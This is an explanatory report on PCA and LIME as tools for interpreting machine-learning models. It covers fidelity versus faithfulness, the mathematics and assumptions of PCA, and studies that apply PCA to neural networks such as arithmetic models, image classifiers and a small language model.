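# Principal component analysis and LIME as explanation tools: what each reveals and where each misleads

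## What do PCA and LIME explain about a model?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and LIME are widely used to help explain machine-learning models. PCA takes a set of vectors, which are lists of numbers of equal length, and finds the directions along which they vary most. Researchers often apply it to the numbers inside a neural network. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction. It alters the input many times, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple model to the results.

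PCA and LIME are both interpretability methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. PCA describes a collection of vectors, while LIME describes how an output responds to changes in an input, and neither description can replace the other.

### A model as a function

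A trained model is a function that returns an output for each input. Suppose a bank has a model that outputs a score for each loan application. The model may use three properties of the application, called features: income, existing debt and years at the current address. The bank grants the loan when the score is above 1.

The simplest version is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.04 for each thousand of income, −0.10 for each thousand of debt and 0.05 for each year at the address. An applicant with an income of 50,000, debts of 8,000 and four years at the address scores 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.4 and gets the loan. With debts of 13,000, the score would be 0.9 and the bank would refuse. This model needs no separate explanation because its weights show how each feature affects the score. Another thousand of debt, for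 example, lowers the score by 0.10 for every applicant.

A neural network is harder to interpret. It passes the three features through one or more layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer of 50 units produces a vector of 50 activations for each applicant, and this vector is the layer's representation of the applicant. The final layer combines the activations into a probability of repayment. Another thousand of debt may change that probability a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another, and the bank can't tell which from any single weight.

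### What each method works on

To use PCA on this network, an analyst feeds in 1,000 applicants and records the 50 activations for each. This gives 1,000 points in a 50-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. The analyst might find that most of the spread lies along the first component and that applicants with high incomes are at one end of it. This would show that the network's representation of these applicants varies mainly with income.

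PCA does not use the network's output. If the bank replaced the final layer with one that approved everybody, the activations in the 50-unit layer would not change, and neither would their principal components. A pattern in a PCA plot may therefore have no effect on any decision. The components also depend on which applicants the analyst fed in, so they describe the network and the sample together. An analyst can also run PCA on the applicants' original features, but the result then describes the applicants rather than a model. Another option is to run it on the network's weights, treating the weights leading into each unit as a vector.

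LIME starts from one applicant, such as a man whom the bank refused. It generates many perturbations, which are altered copies of his application with a different income, debt or time at the address. It gets the network's probability for each copy and fits a linear model to those probabilities, counting the copies that resemble the original more heavily. The linear model is called a surrogate model because it is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Its weights are the explanation, and they might show that debt sharply lowered this man's probability while his time at the address made little difference.

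This calculation uses nothing from inside the network. If the bank switched to a network that had more layers and different weights but returned the same probability for every possible input, LIME would give the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies it draws. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, also classes LIME among the techniques that analyse inputs and outputs instead of internal workings.

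This difference also affects who can use each method. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interfaces to most widely deployed language models expose, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely next words. An outsider therefore can't run PCA on such a model's activations. LIME needs only a numerical output, which can be a yes or no coded as 1 or 0.

### Where the two methods came from

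Pearson (1901) introduced PCA in *On Lines and Planes of Closest Fit to Systems of Points*, long before machine learning, to represent a cloud of measurements by a straight line or a plane rather than to explain a model. The usual technique, least-squares regression, requires the analyst to pick one variable to predict, and the line changes with the choice. For example, the best line for predicting a man's height from his leg length differs from the best line for predicting his leg length from his height. Pearson wanted a single line for cases where every variable is observed with error, so he minimised the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. In his worked example of ten points, the two regression lines have slopes of −0.540 and −0.566, and his line has a slope of −0.546.

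This construction treats no variable as the output, which is why PCA has no place for one today. Harold Hotelling developed the method for statistical variables in a 1933 paper in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. Its use on neural networks came decades later. Barez and colleagues cite Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries its activations forward. He used the components to trace those activations from word to word.

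Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain the predictions of any classifier, treating the model as a black box. In their first example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the disease. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025.

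### Fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate can be judged on its fidelity and its faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether the explanation identifies what the model uses to produce its output. Fidelity is fairly easy to measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the common practice of running both models on the same inputs and comparing the outputs by accuracy, squared error or correlation. For a local surrogate such as LIME's, the comparison covers only inputs near the one being explained.

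High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose a bank's model approves only applicants who earn more than 30,000, and in the bank's 1,000 past records, everyone above that income owns a home and nobody else does. A surrogate with the rule "approve homeowners" agrees with the model in all 1,000 cases, so its fidelity on those records is perfect, but it relies on a feature the model does not use. The two would disagree about a tenant earning 45,000, but the records contain no such applicant.

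Correlated features are common in real data, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that explanation models often depend on different variables from the black box for this reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model that predicts from race could match such a model fairly well while giving a false account of it. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool widely used in the US justice system, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her objection shows that the inference was unsafe, but it does not establish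 what COMPAS computes. She claims only that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

LIME has some protection against this error because its perturbations can change income and home ownership separately. In the bank's case, they would include tenants with high incomes, and the surrogate would be fitted to the model's predictions for them too. But no amount of querying can reveal how the model gets from input to output. One network might compute the ratio of debt to income in a single unit, while another might produce the same probabilities through dozens of units without ever computing that ratio. LIME cannot distinguish between these networks, so it can accurately show which inputs matter but not the steps in between.

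Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model actually uses. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision tree classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features it used. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these features on average. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, which a fidelity score alone does not provide. However, the test works only on models simple enough to understand without LIME, and good results on them may not carry over to a large network.

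Authors use these terms differently. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near the input, which is fidelity in the sense above. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports that LIME explanations were not faithful on three credit datasets: when used as rules for predicting the outcome, they had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. These rates measure disagreements between outputs, so they too concern fidelity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list a dozen or so rival terms and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They suggest that an explanation that convinces a judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

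Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues provide evidence on this assumption from eleven language models. Their "surrogates" are whole models, with open ones standing in for closed ones. Using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far each deletion shifted a model's log-odds between the two answers. They then compared pairs of models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's accounts for. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, so even when two models gave similar answers, different sentences often drove them.

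Some of that gap arises because the first figure pools true and false cases. Two models that are usually right will agree strongly across the pooled cases because both separate true from false. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² for the answers was 0.66 overall but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups, and across models the gap reversed when both answered correctly. The safer conclusion is that agreement on answers makes models look more alike than they are.

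Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation should be. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model superfluous, while a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions, she would replace black boxes with models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that every explanation loses information. But because a counter-example can be found for any method, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This graded view suits LIME better, because LIME's surrogate is only meant to hold near one input. But it gives users the harder job of deciding how much error is acceptable for a particular decision.

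### The model, the data and the world

Even a faithful explanation describes how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin states explicitly that "explanation" has this meaning in this literature. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A good explanation of a model trained on those data would list the ID number as a reason for the prediction. That would be true of the model and very useful to its developers, but a doctor would learn nothing about the disease from it. Similarly, a LIME explanation that gives income a large positive weight shows that the bank's model responds to income, but not that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

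The model can also differ from the data it was trained on. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) predicted medical insurance costs with a neural network and an ordinary linear model, and scored them using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.87 and the linear model 0.78. Eshbaugh then fitted a second linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions instead of the true costs. The surrogate matched those predictions closely, with an R² of 0.92, but scored only 0.67 against the true costs, worse than the first linear model. It had probably copied some of the network's errors, because the two linear models would have been nearly the same if the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every combination of features.

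This surrogate covered the whole dataset, whereas LIME's covers the surroundings of one input, so the figures do not carry over to LIME directly. Eshbaugh's second experiment, on California house prices, shows that fidelity may reveal little about accuracy. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both inside that range and among the 10% of homes with the highest incomes. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate inside the range but worse among the high-income homes, a reversal that an analyst could not have detected from the fidelity score alone.

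## How does PCA work, and what does it assume?

PCA starts from a table with one row for each data point and one column for each variable. For the bank's network, the rows are applicants and the columns are the units of a layer. A table with four applicants and two units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose unit A's activations for the four applicants are 7, 4, 4 and 5, and unit B's are 4, 4, 1 and 3.

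### From a table to its components

The analyst first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean. The means here are 5 and 3, so the applicants become the points (2, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −2) and (0, 0). Without this step, the distance between the origin and the average applicant would count as spread.

The analyst next computes the covariance matrix, a square table of how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. The variance of unit A is the sum of its squared centred values divided by one less than the number of applicants, or (4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2. Unit B also has a variance of 2. To find the covariance, the analyst multiplies each applicant's two centred values, adds the products and again divides by 3, which gives (2 − 1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. The covariance matrix is therefore [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with the variances on the diagonal. For all 50 units, it would hold 50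 variances and 1,225 different covariances.

A direction in this two-dimensional space is a pair of numbers (a, b) with a² + b² = 1, so that its length is 1. An applicant's position along it is a times the value for unit A plus b times the value for unit B. The variance of these positions is 2a² + 2ab + 2b², which simplifies to 2 + 2ab. It reaches its maximum of 3 when a and b both equal 1/√2, or about 0.707. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, has a variance of 1.

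Solving the same problem with 50 variables requires a general method, which *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) derives. If S is the covariance matrix and v is a direction written as a column of numbers, the variance along v is vᵀSv. Maximising this while holding the length of v at 1 leads to the equation Sv = λv. A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, which means that multiplying it by S stretches or shrinks it but leaves it on the same line. Its eigenvalue, λ, equals the variance along v. In the example, multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so the eigenvalue is 3. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second has the next largest, and so on. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can always be chosen to be perpendicular, so one calculation produces all the components.

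The last step is to project the points onto the components. The four applicants score 2.12, 0, −2.12 and 0 on the first component and 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 and 0 on the second. The first component has a loading of 0.707 for each unit, so an applicant scores highly on it when both units are more active than usual. The first component explains 75% of the variance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, 3/(3 + 1). The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the original variances, here 2 + 2.

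Jolliffe and Cadima show how to read loadings using nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and all its loadings have the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. The second explains 16.7%. Its loadings are negative for the three length measurements and positive for the six height and width measurements, so it describes shape. "Size" and "shape" are the researchers' interpretations of the loadings that PCA produced.

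Authors use different vocabulary for PCA. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the column of scores and find it confusing when others use the term for the direction. This report uses it for the direction. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes the weights that combine variables into scores from the loadings that rebuild the variables from the scores. The two are the same in ordinary PCA but differ in some variants.

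### The best approximation in squared error

The singular value decomposition (SVD) also finds the components, without requiring a covariance matrix. It writes any table of numbers as a product of three matrices, ULVᵀ. When the table is the centred data, the columns of V are the loadings and UL contains the scores. L has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each component's variance is the square of its singular value divided by one less than the number of data points. The singular values of the four-applicant table are 3 and √3, so the variances are 9/3 = 3 and 3/3 = 1, as before.

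The SVD also shows in what sense the leading components are a good summary. If the analyst sets all but the k largest singular values to zero and multiplies the matrices back together, the result is a table of rank k, meaning that k directions are enough to build every row. Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that no other table of rank k has a smaller sum of squared differences from the original. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, use this result to define PCA as an approximation problem, without mentioning variance.

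In the example, keeping one component replaces the centred points with (1.5, 1.5), (0, 0), (−1.5, −1.5) and (0, 0). The squared errors are 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 3. The squared values in the centred table add up to 12, so the approximation loses 25%, which is the share of variance along the component the analyst dropped. Keeping unit A and replacing unit B with its mean would double the error to 6.

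This guarantee applies only to the numbers in the table, so a small squared error in a layer's activations doesn't guarantee a small error in the network's output. The theorem also doesn't determine how many components to keep. According to Jolliffe and Cadima, many analysts keep enough to explain 70% of the variance, but that threshold is subjective.

### Signs and rotations

If v satisfies Sv = λv, then so does −v. The sign of a component is therefore arbitrary, and two programs can return opposite versions of it from the same data. In Jolliffe and Cadima's plot the large teeth are on the left, but other software might put them on the right. Flipping a component reverses the signs of all its loadings and scores together, so its meaning stays the same even if high incomes now go with low scores instead of high ones. An analyst comparing components from two layers or two training runs has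 to align the signs first.

Components with nearly equal eigenvalues are unstable in a more troublesome way. Suppose that, across all possible applicants, two units each have a variance of 2 and no covariance. A sample of 100 applicants will rarely show a covariance of exactly zero. If it is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 2.1 and 1.9 and the first component is (1, 1)/√2. If another sample has a covariance of −0.1, the eigenvalues are the same but the first component is (1, −1)/√2, which is 90 degrees away. The first component is much steadier when the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, as in the four-applicant table. Raising the variance of unit A from 2 to 2.4 then turns the component by less than six degrees.

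In a layer with many units, two components that explain nearly equal variance can rotate within the plane they span from one sample to the next, while the plane itself hardly moves. An analyst who labels one "income" and the other "debt" may find both labels wrong in the next sample, even though the pair still captures the same part of the representation. It is safer to treat such components as a pair and compare planes instead of single directions.

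Some analysts rotate components to make the loadings easier to interpret. A rotation within the space of the first k components keeps their combined variance but divides it more evenly among them. One drawback, according to Jolliffe and Cadima, is that including one more component can change the rotated components considerably, whereas it never changes the unrotated ones.

Another option is to force many loadings to zero. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a study of winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere. The ordinary first component explained 21% of the variance and involved both the Atlantic and, less strongly, the Pacific. A simplified version explained 17%, and the Atlantic completely dominated it. This small loss of explained variance changed the description of the main pattern, so a component's loadings are one good summary among several.

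### Variance as a sign of importance

Using PCA only to describe data requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. Shlens (2014) notes in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* that PCA produces an answer for any dataset, with no settings to adjust. The assumptions matter when someone treats the components as meaningful, for example as the main things a network represents.

PCA's central assumption is that directions with high variance are the important ones. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) justifies this by saying that these directions separate the data points more clearly and so carry more useful information. Shlens justifies it by the ratio of signal to noise. In his example, three cameras film a ball bouncing on a spring from different angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so the data have six dimensions. The ball moves along a single line,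 and PCA recovers that line because almost all the variance is along it.

The example works because the camera noise is small compared with the movement of the ball. If one camera shook by more than the ball moved, the first component would follow the shaking. Shlens calls the assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. In a neural network, the variance along a direction measures how much the activations differ between inputs. The later layers determine how much those differences affect the output, so a feature in a low-variance direction can still have an effect.

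### Comparable units

Variance depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the first column of the small table held amounts of money in thousands, and the analyst converted them to hundreds. Every number in the column would be ten times larger, and the covariance matrix would become [[200, 10], [10, 2]], with eigenvalues of about 200.5 and 1.5. The first component would be about (0.999, 0.050), almost the same as the first variable alone, and would explain 99.3% of the variance. This higher percentage would not show that the summary is better, because it comes entirely from the choice of units.

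The usual remedy is to standardise the variables by dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. The covariance matrix of the standardised columns is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], whether money is measured in thousands or hundreds. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first component is again (1, 1)/√2 and explains 75% of the variance.

Standardising also affects the result, because it gives every variable the same variance whether or not the original differences in variance were meaningful. *PCA*, a set of online course notes, gives the example of genetic data, where standardising makes variation at a site with a very rare variant count as much as variation at a site where people commonly differ. Similarly, the activations in one layer have no conflicting units of measurement, and standardising them would give a neuron that barely responds to anything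 as much weight as the most responsive one. The choice made little difference for the fossil teeth, where all nine measurements are in the same units. The first two components explained 95.5% of the variance without standardising and 93.7% with it.

Standardising also doesn't prevent double counting. With three uncorrelated standardised variables, every direction explains a third of the variance. If the analyst adds a copy of one variable, the direction shared by the two copies explains half. The course notes suggest merging or removing variables whose correlation is above 0.9 in absolute value. In a network, many units that respond to the same property of the input would similarly increase the share of variance explained by that property's component, although an analyst may want to count this duplication as part of the representation.

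### Straight and perpendicular directions

Each score is a weighted sum of the original variables, so PCA can only describe structure along straight lines and flat planes. Shlens gives the example of a person riding a Ferris wheel. The angle of the wheel alone determines the rider's position. But if an analyst records the horizontal and vertical positions at regular intervals, the points form a circle with the same variance in every direction. PCA then returns two components that each explain 50% of the variance, and neither is the angle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the directions of the components are also arbitrary. Converting the positions to an angle and a distance from the centre would solve the problem, but the analyst would need to suspect a circle before trying this.

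PCA also requires its components to be perpendicular, even when the causes behind the data are not. *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis* describes PCA as assuming that the data are linear mixtures of perpendicular hidden variables. Suppose instead that two independent causes, each with a variance of 1, push the data along directions 45 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], and its first component lies halfway between the two causes, 22.5 degrees from each. This component explains about 85% of the variance, but neither it nor the second component matches either cause.

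This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, which guarantees that the first component gives the best one-dimensional approximation, but not that it follows the directions that generated the data. Shlens attributes the gap to the fact that PCA removes only correlation. Scores on different components may still depend on each other in more complicated ways, as the horizontal and vertical positions on the wheel do. Independent component analysis, a related method, looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. It can separate causes that are not perpendicular, provided at most one of them follows a normal distribution, but Shlens notes that its solutions are sometimes hard to compute.

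### A representative sample

The course notes show how much the choice of sample matters, using three floral traits measured in two subspecies of the wildflower *Clarkia xantiana*. With 45 plants of each subspecies, the first component explained 84.6% of the variance. The share fell with 45 plants of one subspecies and 3 of the other, and fell further when the proportions were reversed. Population geneticists have long argued over conclusions drawn from such samples.

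A formula accounts for most of this effect. Suppose a fraction p of the data belongs to a group whose average is a distance D from the average of the rest, and both groups have the same spread around their own averages. The difference between the groups adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line joining the averages. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and about 0.06 when one has 3 of the 48 plants. The difference between the subspecies therefore contributes less than a quarter as much variance, although the plants are the same. The formula gives the same value whichever subspecies is rare, so the further fall probably reflects different amounts of variation within each subspecies.

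A sample can also be too small for the number of variables. With 500 inputs and a layer of 4,000 units, at most 499 components have any variance. Jolliffe and Cadima cite research showing that, when variables far outnumber data points, the components of a sample may differ greatly from those of the population. They add that these results usually assume a few structured components among many dimensions of noise. A network's activations may not meet that assumption.

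### How a small cluster can turn the first component

The same formula shows how a minority of the data can determine the first component. Take a large dataset with the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and shift 15% of the points by a distance of 5 along (1, −1)/√2. The shift adds 0.15 × 0.85 × 25, or about 3.2, to the variance in that direction, which rises from 1 to about 4.2. The variance along (1, 1)/√2 is still 3. The first component is now (1, −1)/√2, at a right angle to the old one, even though 85% of the points have not moved. Any shift greater than about 4 has the same effect. The added variance grows with the square of the distance, so an even smaller group can do this if it is shifted far enough.

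Li, Li and Yao (2026), in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, call this problem mean-shift contamination. Their two-dimensional illustration also has 15% of the points in a shifted cluster, and the first component is almost perpendicular to that of the remaining data. They then simulated 1,000 data points with 900 variables and shifted 5% of the points. They measured the cosine of the angle between the first component PCA found and the true one, which is 1 when the two lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. Over 200 trials, PCA on centred data averaged 0.09. Several methods designed to resist outliers did little better, averaging between 0.08 and 0.14.

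Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the original components still remain among the leading ones but change rank. Their correction adds a second, artificial shift to the data and runs PCA again. It then discards the components whose eigenvalues change, because those come from a shifted cluster. In the same simulation, this raised the average cosine to 0.96. The correction worked less well when there were only a tenth as many variables as data points and the shifted cluster was small.

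The proof assumes that the cluster shifts in a random direction, unrelated to the structure of the other data. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to every original component, so the shift stays separate from them. A real subgroup's shift may not be random. If 5% of the bank's applicants were companies with much higher incomes than the individuals, the shift could lie along a direction in which individuals already vary, and it would then mix with that component instead of displacing it. The companies might also be what the analyst wants to find. PCA cannot show whether a cluster is contamination or a discovery, but the analyst can run it with and without the companies to see how much they change the results.

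## What has PCA revealed inside neural networks?

Some of PCA's clearest pictures come from small networks that learn to calculate, because researchers already know what a good solution looks like. A common task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 12 numbers, from 0 to 11, the sum of 7 and 11 is 18 − 12 = 6. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no sign that 3 comes after 2, and has to return their sum. It learns a vector for each symbol, called an embedding.

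### A circle and a spiral

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Liu and colleagues (2022) to describe a network that had mastered this task. The network's embeddings form a circle along the first two principal components. To see how the network uses the circle, an analyst takes a grid of points in the plane of the two components, converts each point back into a full-length vector, feeds it through the rest of the network and records the answer. The answers divide the plane into slices. The network averages the embeddings of its two inputs and returns the answer for the slice where the average lies.

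A clock face shows why this works. The numbers 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. On the clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 9. The slices around 3 and 9 therefore both correspond to the answer 6. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, but a circle with an odd number of evenly spaced points has no opposite pairs.

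The circle describes a particular trained network. Kitouni and colleagues note that networks can learn several algorithms for simple arithmetic, depending on their random starting weights and training settings.

They then trained networks on measurements of 3,363 atomic nuclei. The inputs were the numbers of protons and neutrons, again as arbitrary symbols, and the outputs included the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. The embeddings formed a spiral along the first three components, with the numbers roughly in order along its axis. Even and odd proton numbers also separated along one of the components. Both patterns have physical counterparts. Binding energy grows roughly in line with the number of particles, and protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

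PCA can produce wave-like patterns from smooth or sequential data that contain no waves, so the spiral could have been an artifact of the method. Kitouni and colleagues compared networks trained on different outputs and found the spiral only when the network had to predict binding energy. The split between even and odd numbers was clearest in networks that predicted separation energies, the energies needed to remove particles from a nucleus. These differences suggest that the patterns came from what the networks learned, since PCA was the same each time.

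The researchers also looked for known physics in the last hidden layer by comparing each component's scores for all the nuclei with the terms of established formulas. The first component resembled the term for the total number of particles, and the seventh resembled the term for pairing. The fifth had a staircase pattern that is absent from the basic formula but resembles a correction from nuclear shell theory, which predicts that nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

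The search covered many components and the published examples are the striking ones, so some of the resemblance could be due to chance. The search also relied on decades of existing theory for formulas to compare with the components, and an analyst studying a network trained on an unfamiliar subject would have no such list.

### Testing whether the network uses a component

A plot shows how activations vary, but an analyst has to change the activations to find out whether the network uses that variation. The simplest change is to remove one component. If x is an activation vector, v is the component and s is x's score on v, the analyst replaces x with x − sv and runs the remaining layers. The change in output measures how much those layers depend on the component.

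In the previous section's table, one applicant has activations of 7 in unit A and 4 in unit B, and her score on the first component is 2.12. Removing that component subtracts 2.12 × 0.707 = 1.5 from each unit, leaving 5.5 and 2.5. If the next layer computes A plus B, its result falls from 11 to 8, the average for all four applicants. If it computes A minus B, the result stays at 3. In that case, the network does not use the first component, even though it explains 75% of the variance.

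An analyst can also do the reverse and keep only the leading components. Kitouni and colleagues set all but the first k components to zero, converted the result back into activations and measured the error in the predicted binding energy. Relatively few components recovered most of the network's performance.

They tested the spiral more directly by fitting a helix to the embeddings and changing its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant amount. Increasing its radius made the predictions fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei, which they think corresponds to the standard formula's penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. These experiments are better evidence that the network uses the spiral than the plot is.

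Interventions can mislead because an altered vector may be unlike anything the network produces in normal use, so the later layers' response to it may be poor evidence of how they normally behave. For example, many points on the map of the modular addition network don't correspond to any number or to the average of any two numbers. An intervention that has no effect can also mislead, because scores on other components may carry the same information in a nonlinear form.

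### Components in image classifiers

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) also used PCA to study how much of a large layer matters for a classification task. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* examines a ResNet-18 network that correctly classified 92.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers recorded activations after an early pooling layer and after each of the network's eight blocks. At each point they standardised the activations, kept the first d principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the scores. They repeated this for values of d from 1 to the layer's full size.

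Two of the classifiers rely on distances. The nearest-neighbour classifier chooses the most common category among the ten most similar training images, and the other chooses the category whose average is nearest. In every layer, both needed only about the first 100 components to reach their best accuracy. In the earlier blocks, further components made the nearest-neighbour classifier worse, probably because it was overfitting. The third classifier, a support vector machine, separates the categories with flat boundaries. In the earlier blocks it kept improving with more components, so the low-variance directions there also contained useful information.

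From the fifth block onwards, all three classifiers behaved alike, and their accuracy reached the network's level within the first ten components. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy. Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which the activations for each category gather tightly around their average.

The components needed for 90% of the best accuracy in the later blocks explained only 20% to 40% of the variance, but the remaining variance could also reflect differences between categories. Ten category averages can differ in at most nine independent directions. If every activation had collapsed to its category's average and the averages were all equally far apart, nine components would each explain about 11% of the variance. Two or three of them would explain only 22% to 33%, even though all the variance reflected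 differences between categories.

Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers on the components and did not alter ResNet-18's activations. Their results therefore show that about 100 components contain enough information for some classifiers, but not that the network's later layers use those components.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) did include an intervention in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. They studied whether principal components explain AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, better than single neurons, which many interpretability methods treat as the natural unit. In its first fully connected layer, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to explain the same share.

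PCA guarantees that the first 42 components explain at least as much variance as any 42 neurons, but the size of the gap shows that large numbers of neurons vary together. The researchers then removed components or neurons in order of variance and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This is evidence that the network uses the leading components, although some of the extra loss may simply reflect the larger amount of variance removed.

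The study also tested whether people could make sense of the components. For each component or neuron, the researchers made a row of images representing points across its range, in order. They showed 22 participants this row next to a shuffled copy and asked which one changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Participants did not have to name what changed, so the test measures only whether people can see a gradual change.

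### Comparison with independent component analysis

Principal components are easier to interpret than neurons, but other methods can find better directions. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, an earlier paper by the same group (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), compared PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which does not require perpendicular directions. The researchers built an artificial layer of 28 edge-detecting filters that differed in three properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether the dark or light side comes first. ICA recovered all three, but PCA missed the angle. The researchers suggest this may be because PCA's components are perpendicular.

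They then applied both methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier. Based on earlier work on its individual neurons, they expected to find seven properties in each layer, including edge angle and several colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second.

Dey and colleagues judged these matches by looking at generated images, and they acknowledge the risk of seeing what they expected. They also studied only early layers, where the likely properties were already known. The results from the artificial filters are stronger evidence because the researchers had chosen the correct answers in advance.

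### A small component that tracked a circuit

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) applied PCA to measurements of how a small language model responds to its training data, rather than to its activations. The model has three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. Some of these, called induction heads, learn to continue repeated phrases. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, induction heads make the model more likely to predict "cat". Wang and Murfet call such repetitions induction patterns.

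In one study, researchers estimated how each of a model's 16 attention heads would respond if training gave slightly more weight to a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. These estimates are called susceptibilities, and each token has 16 of them, one per head. When the researchers ran PCA on these 16-number vectors, the first component explained 95.75% of the variance and the second only 2.24%. Yet the second component picked out induction patterns, with tokens that continued a repeated phrase having strongly negative scores on it.

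Wang and Murfet tested this link by training new models. In one version, tokens scoring below −2 on the second component had no weight in training, tokens scoring above 0 had normal weight, and those in between had partial weight. Other versions doubled or quadrupled the weight of the strongly negative tokens, and a control gave every token normal weight. The researchers trained four models of each kind.

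Suppressing the tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them more weight made the heads form earlier. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, but models trained with four times the weight on these tokens often had three. So although the component explained only about 2% of the variance, it identified training data that the model needed to form induction heads.

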